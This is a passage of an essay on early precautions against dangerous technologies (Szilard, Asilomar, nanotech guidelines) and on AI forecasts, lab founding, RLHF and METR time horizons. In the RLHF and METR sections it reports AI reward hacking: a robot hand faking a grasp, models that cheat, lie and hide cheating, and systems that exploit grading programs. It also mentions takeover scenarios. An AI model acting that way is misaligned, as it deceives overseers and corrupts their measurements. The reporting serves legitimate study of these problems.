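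Joliot refused because he believed in open science. His team expected nuclear power to come long before nuclear weapons, and they needed publications to raise money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A mistaken news release had also led them to think that Americans had already published the important result. In April they reported between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done the same.

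If Joliot had agreed, German research would probably have started later, but perhaps not by much. Fission was already public, and *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, 1986) describes it as common knowledge that a hugely destructive bomb had come closer. German physicists could have measured the neutrons on their own, and war was only five months away. Weart writes that the plan came within an inch of success. That is a fair description of the negotiations, but it is little evidence of how long the secret would have lasted.

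### The graphite figure and the letter to Roosevelt

Szilard had more success in 1940. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few neutrons, so graphite, a form of carbon, would work. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually sided with Szilard. Later that year German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough.

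This is the best evidence that Szilard's efforts changed anything. If Columbia had published its figure, a German physicist might have noticed the discrepancy and repeated the measurement. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany would have needed much more than a working moderator to build a bomb, and MIRI notes that the German programme fell far behind the American one for several unrelated reasons. MIRI judges that Szilard probably slowed Germany in expectation, though this may not have made much difference. Szilard could not have known in 1940 how much the figure would matter, so withholding it was a good decision even if it turned out not to matter.

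The secrecy was also incomplete. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper that predicted how a reactor could make plutonium, which became the material of the Nagasaki bomb. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with fission, published the key step of the process. Other scientists protested, and within weeks American journals were sending papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Szilard had proposed a similar system five years earlier, but most of his colleagues accepted one only when the German army was overrunning France.

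Szilard also tried to speed up American atomic research while he was trying to slow Germany's. In a letter of August 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs, and Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. The Nuclear Museum's *The Einstein-Szilard Letter* (2017) gives the usual account, in which the letter led to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

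Wellerstein disagrees. He told Grace that the committee paid only for modest experiments, and that by 1941 the Americans thought a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. A British committee then concluded that the United States could build one. The chairman of the American committee did not pass on the British report, so a British visitor took the argument to Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's war research. Bush took over the work and sped it up, and by late 1942 it had become a programme to produce bombs. Wellerstein doubts that the timing would have changed much without the letter, because some other part of the government would have formed a similar committee. He admits that this is speculative, and that the original committee may have kept some scientists from taking up other war work.

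On this account, Szilard's warning contributed little to starting the American programme, and his secrecy campaign probably contributed little to Germany's failure. Nobody can precisely weigh these effects against each other. If the standard account is right instead, his work is a worse example of reducing danger, because he would have helped create the weapon to beat a rival that was far from having one.

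Wellerstein thinks Szilard's most important contribution was the system of secrecy. The government took it over from the physicists, and the army then took it over from the civilians. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary, but it outlasted the war.

Szilard, Bohr and Bush also foresaw a nuclear arms race. Bush lobbied during the war for international control of atomic weapons, under which the United States would give up its bombs before anyone else had any. The idea was popular, even among some military men, until relations with the Soviet Union worsened. The forecast was right and influential people believed it, but this did not prevent the arms race.

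### The pause in genetic engineering

Biologists took a warning about recombinant DNA seriously within months, whereas Szilard's colleagues had resisted him for years. Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that can cause cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but decided not to after another scientist, Robert Pollack, told him it was dangerous. A year later Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to combine DNA from any two organisms, so many more laboratories could attempt such experiments.

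In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports that everybody complied, although nobody enforced the moratorium and many scientists disliked it. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar in California with some lawyers, officials and journalists.

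The conference recommended that the research continue with four levels of precaution, and that scientists keep putting off a few experiments. The precautions included physical barriers and weakened strains of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made the resulting rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. Over the next few years scientists created huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm, and the NIH relaxed the rules. Berg and another organiser, Maxine Singer, wrote in 1995 that most of these experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

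Biologists now widely agree that the research turned out to be fairly safe, but they disagree about whether scientists should have known this in 1975. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the call for a moratorium and then turned against regulation. Stanley Cohen, a pioneer of the technique, complained of a witch hunt in which people were afraid to express contrary views. Berg, however, has said that scientists learned only later that microbes in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. Grace found no strong evidence that disaster was narrowly avoided, and no strong arguments for safety that people should have recognised at the time.

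Without the moratorium, some research would probably have advanced several months sooner and no epidemic would have followed. But scientists would have been more careless in the laboratory, because the field had attracted people with no training in handling microbes and the new rules forced them to learn. Berg and the geneticist George Church both count this training among Asilomar's most important results. Congress or local governments might also have imposed stricter rules, since avoiding outside regulation was a strong motive for many who attended.

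Nobody knows whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. The weakened bacteria turned out to be hardier than their makers believed. Grace also gives an example in which dangerous organisms escape once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. These procedures would halve the number of illnesses if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but if it destroyed civilisation, they would only delay that by about a month.

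Asilomar also involved less foresight than its reputation suggests. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, knew of nobody who had predicted the efficient new methods. He recalled that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because they had enough to do with what was already possible. The organisers deliberately left out biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* adds that the 1975 approach equated containment with safety, which no longer helps with organisms meant for release, such as genetically modified crops.

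The biologists had advantages that AI developers may lack. Their field was small, one funder could enforce the rules, and few companies were involved. Even so, several participants noticed that scientists tended to consider other people's experiments risky and their own safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away the danger if it had threatened his own work.

### Rules for machines that did not arrive

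The Foresight Institute started earlier, because Drexler thought engineers could anticipate molecular machines long before they could build them. In February 1999 it helped organise a workshop in Monterey, California, that drafted guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. The guidelines cited the NIH rules on recombinant DNA as an example of self-regulation. Their main rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural environment. Designers could ensure this by, for instance, making replicators depend on an artificial fuel or on instructions broadcast from outside. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve and recommended making replicators traceable. Compliance was voluntary, and the institute revised the text several times up to 2006.

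The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in January 2000, mostly supported work on very small structures in materials, electronics and medicine rather than on Drexler's assemblers. This work raised more ordinary safety questions, such as whether tiny particles damage the lungs. The chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly with Drexler over whether assemblers were possible, and nobody has built a general-purpose one. Chemists have learned to fold DNA into chosen shapes and to design new proteins, which is close to the first step Drexler proposed in 1981, but the resulting molecules are not self-copying factories.

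Drexler's design also changed. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-roaming replicators, because fixed machinery would be simpler and more efficient. The guidelines had therefore concentrated on a kind of machine that Drexler, their main inspiration, now thought unnecessary. Ord called this problem nearsightedness. But the central rule is broad enough to remain sensible if somebody builds a replicator another way.

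The guidelines probably made little difference to research, since hardly any of it involved replicators. They also did little harm. The earlier warnings may have done more. "Grey goo", Drexler's name for replicators that consume everything around them, attracted so much attention that in 2004 he told *Nature* he wished he had never used it. The phrase gave researchers who wanted public money a good reason to distance themselves from his whole programme, including the parts about safety.

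### Why preparation is hard to score

Nobody can yet say whether the guidelines succeeded or failed, because the assemblers they prepare for do not exist. Calling them a failure would be fair if assemblers are impossible, but not if assemblers arrive in, say, 2060 and their builders follow the rules. Anyone judging Szilard's preparations in 1938 would have called them a failure too.

Even when the technology arrives, a good outcome is weak evidence about how dangerous it was. Suppose that in 1975 one scientist gives recombinant DNA a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it 0.1 per cent. No catastrophe occurs. The first scientist gave this result a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.999, so it favours the second by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. A listener who had found them equally credible should now think there is a 53 per cent chance that the second was right.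 If the first scientist's estimate assumed no precautions, the result is even weaker evidence against it, because precautions may have prevented a catastrophe.

A larger collection of cases would help, and Grace's two studies were a start. They grew out of a conversation with Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had listed features of AI safety work that made it look unpromising to him: the danger is new, few respected scientists are worried, the prediction is complicated, the solution has few other uses, and people work with little feedback, starting fifteen years or more ahead. Grace wanted to know whether any successful effort had shared these features. Szilard's patent came fairly close, though it preceded the bomb by only eleven years. Asilomar was a weaker match because it had strong scientific support and dealt with immediate dangers.

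In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for more examples. He gathered leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty, then spent about half an hour on each of 20 cases. He scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, much like Berger's but with the severity of the threat added. The number of years in advance and the lack of feedback made up about two-thirds of the weight. One case had too little information to score, and the other 19 averaged 5.6. None scored higher than Szilard, whom he included for comparison.

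| Case | Score | Weakness as an example of early action |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard (for comparison) | 7.24 | Some of his main efforts came only after the discovery of fission |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | People could learn from results throughout |
| Open Quantum Safe, a project to protect encryption from quantum computers | 6.80 | Little information about how it began |
| Preparation for solar storms | 6.74 | Many scientists already worked on it |
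| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | Unclear which particular actions were prescient |
| Protecting the Cavendish banana from a fungus | 6.12 | Many chances to learn as the disease spread |
| Asilomar (for comparison) | 5.70 | The dangers were immediate |
| The supposed US–Soviet missile gap | 3.22 | A response to a problem people thought they already had |

The survey found no clear example of prescient action, but it found six cases that further study might show to be examples. Even the highest-scoring case is doubtful. Alexander Fleming warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that careless use of penicillin could breed resistant bacteria, and AI Impacts dates the first documented cases of resistance more than 20 years later. That appears to be a mistake, because doctors were already finding penicillin-resistant bacteria in patients in the 1940s. On the survey's most heavily weighted criterion,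 a case gets 9.6 points for 20 years of notice and 2.75 for none. If Korzekwa credited Fleming with the full 20 years, correcting this would lower the case's overall score by about 3 points, to roughly 4.

The scores also measure how closely a case resembles work on AI risk, not whether the work succeeded. Szilard's patent scores well as an example of early action, but it achieved almost nothing.

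The way researchers find cases causes them to miss others. People remember Szilard because somebody built the bomb, and Asilomar because its participants became famous and wrote about it. Someone who spent the 1930s warning about an invention that never worked has probably left no trace on the internet. A quiet precaution that prevented a disaster is just as hard to find, because no disaster drew attention to it. Missing the failures makes early work look better than it is, while missing the successes makes it look worse, and nobody knows which group is larger. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars*, which describes its research as very light, identifies only two clear cases of scientists calling for a pause until they had met to discuss a danger, though it lists other contenders.

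### How far the comparison reaches a hard takeoff

Ord (2022) recommends treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a nearby country rather than a map. The comparison is fairly close for a soft takeoff. Szilard and his colleagues had more than six years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb, and they learned in stages that fission released neutrons, then roughly how many, then that graphite would work as a moderator. The biologists could begin with strict rules and relax them as the evidence came in. Developers who release increasingly capable AI systems over several years could do much the same.

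A hard takeoff would remove most of what made these efforts work. Szilard won over his colleagues only after sixteen months of argument, and the fall of France did more to persuade them than he did. The moratorium succeeded because every dangerous experiment needed a scientist who could decide not to do it. Once a machine had begun to improve itself, scientists might no longer have that choice. Vinge's imprisoned superhuman would also look for weaknesses in the rules that confined it, which bacteria do not do.

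The preparation that people finished before the news broke carries over best. Szilard recognised the importance of fission at once because he had spent five years thinking about chain reactions, and that advantage would matter even more in a transition that lasted four days. But he had no authority to act on what he understood, and had to spend the first months writing letters. In a hard takeoff, somebody with his knowledge would also need the power to stop an experiment before it began.

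Korzekwa's survey suggests one reason for hope. None of his cases scored above 7 out of 10 for lack of feedback, and several that had seemed to offer none turned out to offer some. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina had earlier hurricanes to learn from, and Swiss officers planning their mountain defences could watch other countries' wars. AI Impacts suggests that feedback may be so common that people preparing for advanced AI will get it too, or that AI may be a rare exception. Weaker AI systems already provide some feedback, which favours the first possibility for a soft takeoff. A hard takeoff without obvious precursors would be an exception almost by definition, and none of these cases shows anyone preparing successfully without feedback.

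## What early writing about superhuman AI predicted and caused

Early writing about superhuman AI is now old enough that several of its predictions can be checked, and some of its readers went on to found AI companies. Whether the predictions were right is a separate question from whether they changed anything, because investors can act on a mistaken forecast.

### Vinge's predictions in 2026

Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge, who quoted that forecast in 1993, said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, but that was easy to predict, since most participants at the 1992 workshop thought the necessary hardware was still far off. His prediction that it would come by 2030 remains open for another four years.

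As of November 2026, nobody has built the superhuman intelligence he meant. The closest outside look at how near one leading AI developer has come is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that human researchers remained in control. In a response carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the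 evidence that METR found most informative.

Some specialists now expect superhuman AI well inside Vinge's range. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. If anything like that happens by 2030, Vinge's range will have been more accurate than the later expert survey Ord relied on, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040.

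Vinge's September 1998 ranking, from the discussion preserved by Finney and colleagues, looks worse. He put first a very hard takeoff among enormous numbers of small networked processors, and he still called that path clear-cut and credible in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010). But the systems that have advanced furthest are large neural networks, which companies train in huge data centres. He put second a world in which nobody gets beyond the limits of software engineering. Developers got round much of that difficulty by training programs on data instead of writing every rule themselves.

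Intelligence amplification, which Vinge ranked joint third, describes Anthropic in late 2026 fairly well. The Indian Express reports that much of the speed-up comes from people using AI models as research assistants. Staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. People often misjudge their own productivity, but even a far smaller gain would count as amplification in Vinge's sense. METR saw signs that AI systems working alone would soon contribute more, so amplification may be only a stage.

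The symptoms are harder to score because Vinge gave no thresholds. He expected machines to take over higher-level jobs, and true technological unemployment to follow. The takeover is under way in research and mathematics, but Todd (2026) finds no large effect on employment or GDP so far in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. People starting their careers may already be affected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to a year's experience make up 7 per cent of new hires at the top 15 technology companies, down from 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023. Some of its forecasters blamed AI for the drop, while others blamed the wider economy.

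Vinge also thought that writers would find themselves unable to picture the near future. Some of them have pictured it rather well.

### Newer forecasts and the people who graded them

In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post predicting the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it for getting nearly everything right. Its errors included predicting American limits on chip exports to China for mid-2024, when they came in late 2022, and a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not appear. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was not a neutral judge, because he had written a new scenario with Kokotajlo.

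*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described how AI might automate first coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

The AI 2027 forecasters graded their own predictions through an organisation called the AI Futures Project. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, at which a step the scenario expects to take 12 months takes about 18. The 65 per cent figure is an average over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75 per cent.

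In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the rise is because it no longer counted some old predictions, including its benchmark scores for mid-2025, which had turned out to be much too high.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
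| Annualised revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | AI Futures Project |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months over American rivals | AI Futures Project |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Todd |
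| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it | AI Futures Project |

A single figure for pace makes the scenario look more accurate than it is, because it treats every missed prediction as merely late. The prediction about China may simply have been wrong. Todd rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but he takes his overall figure of 70 to 90 per cent from the people who wrote the scenario, so that figure is not an independent assessment.

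By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) thought that AI progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on one measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they used METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to calculate that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that result a chance of under 4 per cent. They now think it likely that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company could do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human team working without AI.

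Others disagree. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such automated researchers in 2027 below 50 per cent, though not far below. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that the real research tasks AI can complete are much shorter than *AI 2027* projected, and that the gap widened between June and October. If he is right, the scenario scored well partly because it was graded on things that are easier to predict, such as revenue.

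The Forecasting Research Institute is a better judge than the AI Futures Project because it grades other people's forecasts, and it has found that experts tend to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025 it asked a panel about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best system would score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15, and that earlier systems had together already solved three. The institute had also found that experts underestimated progress on three other tests.

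Knowing the subject well does not seem to have helped forecasters much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022, including specialists and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). The two groups did about equally well on 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025.

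Forecasters do not always err in the same direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a survey whose respondents overestimated AI's benchmark performance but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. They predicted a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best system reached 81 per cent.

The largest forecasting error Todd reports is in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

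On this record, people who took superhuman AI seriously early on were closer to the truth than most specialists, at least about the direction of events. Their picture of the danger has changed little. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described nearly the same world in 2016 as he does now. That could mean Christiano saw clearly or has been slow to revise his views, and only the next few years can settle which.

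### From readers to builders

The clearest link between Singularity writing and an institution is Vinge's influence on Eliezer Yudkowsky. On an autobiographical page from about 2000, Yudkowsky recalled reading a passage by Vinge as a teenager and knowing at once how he would spend his life. It did not make him cautious. In September 1998 he told the email list that he could build a mind beyond human ability within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and a budget like the Manhattan Project's. He thought the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

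Vernor Vinge's writing drew Eliezer Yudkowsky to the idea of building a superhuman AI. In 2000 he and two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create one. He soon concluded that it would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it good aims. The institute turned to that problem, and in 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It never built a superhuman AI, and after more thought about the subject Yudkowsky became one of the best-known opponents of building one.

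DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, is a more mixed case. Legg has said that he formed his expectations about AI around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil. That book is an enthusiastic forecast, so his account is evidence that writing about the Singularity leads people to build AI, but not that warnings do. Hassabis had worked on AI for computer games in the 1990s and later took a doctorate in neuroscience to learn how minds work. He would very probably have gone into AI without the influence of Vinge or Yudkowsky.

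DeepMind's early funding is easier to trace. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference that the Singularity Institute organised. Hassabis has said that they used the conference to approach Peter Thiel, an investor who also supported the institute, and that he caught Thiel's interest by talking about chess. Thiel's fund became one of the company's first backers.

Few investors in 2010 wanted to fund a company that promised general AI, so losing Thiel might have delayed DeepMind by a year or more. It probably would not have delayed the field much longer than that. In late 2012, Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Baidu and DeepMind were already bidding against one another to hire the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

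The evidence about OpenAI, the company that released ChatGPT, is better because some of it dates from before the company existed. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in the summer of 2014. In August, Elon Musk publicly recommended it and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran a startup investment firm, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

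That May, Altman wrote to Musk in an email that later came out in a lawsuit between them. He thought people almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If somebody was going to do it anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He, Musk and several others announced OpenAI in December.

Like Vinge's 1993 essay, the email describes a danger that nobody can prevent. It also mentions an ordinary commercial fact, that Google was ahead, and both founders may have wanted a rival to Google for reasons unrelated to extinction. Ilya Sutskever, whom they recruited to lead the research, was one of the two students Google had hired with Hinton, and his interest in neural networks did not depend on a book.

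In 2023 Altman wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman saw OpenAI's founding first-hand, but not DeepMind's. Yudkowsky was also a fierce critic of OpenAI, and Altman seems to have been partly teasing him.

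### A safety method that made chatbots useful

The effects of a technical discovery are easier to follow than those of a book. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which dealt with a problem that safety researchers had discussed for years. A machine that learns by trial and error needs a score to maximise, but people can often recognise what they want without being able to write a formula for it.

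The method lets people compare examples instead:

1. The machine tries something, and a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
3. The machine practises until its behaviour earns high scores from the reward model.
4. People compare new clips, which corrects the reward model where it has gone wrong.

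If clip A has score *a* and clip B has score *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

*e^a* / (*e^a* + *e^b*).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, for instance, the predicted chance that the person chooses A is about 73 per cent. If people keep choosing B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, without anyone having to define a backflip.

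OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language models, which on their own only continue a piece of text and often don't do what the user wants. In 2022 they reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same general method and released it that November. In his introduction to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the interviewer Rob Wiblin calls the method a key technique that made ChatGPT possible.

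This was arguably a success for early safety work. Developers adopted the method willingly because it made their product better, which avoided the usual difficulty of asking competitors to give something up. It also gave researchers real systems in which to study how training goes wrong. Christiano defended the work in 2023, arguing that simple methods like this are a natural step towards harder ones. He added that holding them back would only have let people underestimate AI for longer and made the eventual change more abrupt.

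But ChatGPT's popularity attracted a great deal of money and many competitors. If the method made this happen sooner, it also left people less time to prepare.

The method also does not fully solve the problem it was meant for. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. In his 2026 lectures, Christiano describes the same fault in far more capable systems. He argues that training now produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to hide it better.

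How much the 2017 paper improved safety, and how much commercial harm it did, both depend on what would have happened without it. Other researchers had already trained simple machines from human ratings and comparisons. Developers can also make a language model more helpful by training it to imitate good answers that people write, and Christiano thought in 2023 that this worked nearly as well. On that view, somebody would have released a popular chatbot fairly soon anyway, and the paper had only a modest effect on both safety and speed.

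### Did the warnings backfire?

One criticism of people who warned about superhuman AI is that their warnings backfired by persuading ambitious readers that somebody could build it soon and that whoever built it first would decide the future. Such readers might reasonably conclude that they should build it themselves. Yudkowsky made part of this criticism in 2021, when he wrote that the launch of OpenAI had badly damaged humanity's chances because it replaced an early spirit of co-operation with an argument about who should control the technology.

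The usual reply is Vinge's 1993 argument about competition, which implies that somebody would have built the technology anyway. The record largely supports this. Much of the technical progress came from people who wanted better image recognition or translation. Hinton's group made its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, using chips designed for video games. Google researchers invented the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, in 2017 while working on translation. Companies bid for Hinton's team almost two years before *Superintelligence* was published.

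These facts show that large companies would have pursued powerful AI. They are weaker evidence of when, or of which companies would have led. By 2021 Google had a conversational language model but had not released it. After ChatGPT appeared, Google treated it as an emergency and rushed out a competing product. The commercial incentive already existed, but that race began only when OpenAI, whose founders had read Bostrom, released ChatGPT.

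My estimate would be worth little here, since nobody has measured the delay, but the reasoning can be made definite.

Suppose that without the warnings, the first popular chatbot would have arrived three years later and serious research on AI safety would have begun ten years later. In that case, the warnings brought AI forward by three years but still left safety researchers seven years further ahead at each stage of the technology. Some of the safety research can be traced to the warnings. In January 2015, a few months after he recommended Bostrom's book, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. But if the early research proves useless against superhuman systems, the warnings' only effect in this example would be to leave three fewer years to prepare. Those years would matter most before a hard takeoff.

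Better evidence could narrow the range. Letters and investment records from before 2015 would show whether other backers were ready to fund DeepMind or a company like OpenAI, and what alternatives the founders had planned. Statements from the time deserve more weight than later recollections, because founders have reasons to present themselves as far-sighted or reluctant. Historians could also compare developers who had read the warnings with those who had not, including Chinese companies that took up neural networks at about the same time. If both groups expanded after the same technical results, such as the one in 2012, commercial incentives explain most of the race. If developers who had read the warnings started years earlier, when there was little money to make, the case that the warnings backfired becomes much stronger. DeepMind's founding in 2010 fits the second pattern, but one company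 is not enough to establish it, especially since one of its founders had wanted to work on AI since his youth.

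## Whether measurable signs would give warning in time

Anyone who prepares for a Singularity needs to know when to use the preparations. The symptoms Vinge described were too vague for that, but researchers now measure AI progress. The best-known measures are the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, their scores across many tests, and the share of AI research they do.

### What an indicator needs

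A useful indicator has to change before the singularity happens. National income won't give warning in time if a laboratory can build a superhuman AI before the rest of the economy has changed much. The indicator also has to be hard to distort, since a company may want to look advanced to investors or harmless to regulators, and an AI system may have learned to cheat on the tests used to measure it. Finally, someone with the power to act has to see the change early enough to finish acting, not just to start.

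Few measures give early warning and are also public and hard to fake. A company's private records of how fast its unreleased models improve would probably show a change early, but outsiders cannot inspect them. Unemployment statistics are public and hard to fake, but by the time machines have displaced millions of workers, people may have made the important decisions years earlier.

### METR's time horizon

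METR expresses an AI system's ability as a length of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task at which a system should succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert needs. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take from a second to many hours.
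2. They run the AI system about eight times on each task and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve passes 50 per cent.

In a simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = *h* ÷ (*h* + *t*),

where *h* is the system's horizon and *t* is the time a person needs. (METR also estimates how steep the curve is for each system.) A system with a 16-hour horizon would then complete half of all 16-hour tasks, 80 per cent of four-hour tasks, and 9 per cent of tasks that take a person a working month of 160 hours.

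At a 9 per cent success rate, ten independent attempts at a month-long task would have a 61 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The real figure would be lower, because a system tends to fail repeatedly for the same reasons, and somebody has to recognise the attempt that worked. But a criminal who needs only one success can exploit an ability long before a company that needs reliability, so a warning set at the 50 per cent horizon may come too late to prevent misuse.

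METR's time horizon for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about three and a half minutes. It is 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) revised the set of tasks and found faster growth, with the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

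The figure for Mythos Preview is a minimum because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Researchers need many tasks that a system fails to find the task length at which it fails half the time, and few of METR's tasks are long enough for the best systems to fail. The measure has therefore lost precision in the range where a warning would be most useful.

Results also depend on how researchers score cheating. Suppose a system attempts 100 eight-hour tasks, completes 40 honestly and passes another 20 by exploiting the program that marks its work. Its horizon is above eight hours if the 20 count as successes and below eight hours if they count as failures. METR did not consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

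A system's time horizon depends even more on the kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared software work with other activities, such as driving and operating a computer through its screen. Systems that could handle programming tasks that take people an hour or more could manage only a couple of minutes' worth of screen work. A single time horizon therefore cannot describe everything a system could do.

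An error in the horizon itself has a fairly small effect on timing. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling and cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent. A 20 per cent cut sets the trend back by about a third of a doubling, or about one month if the horizon doubles every 89 days. An error in the doubling time matters more, because it grows with every doubling.

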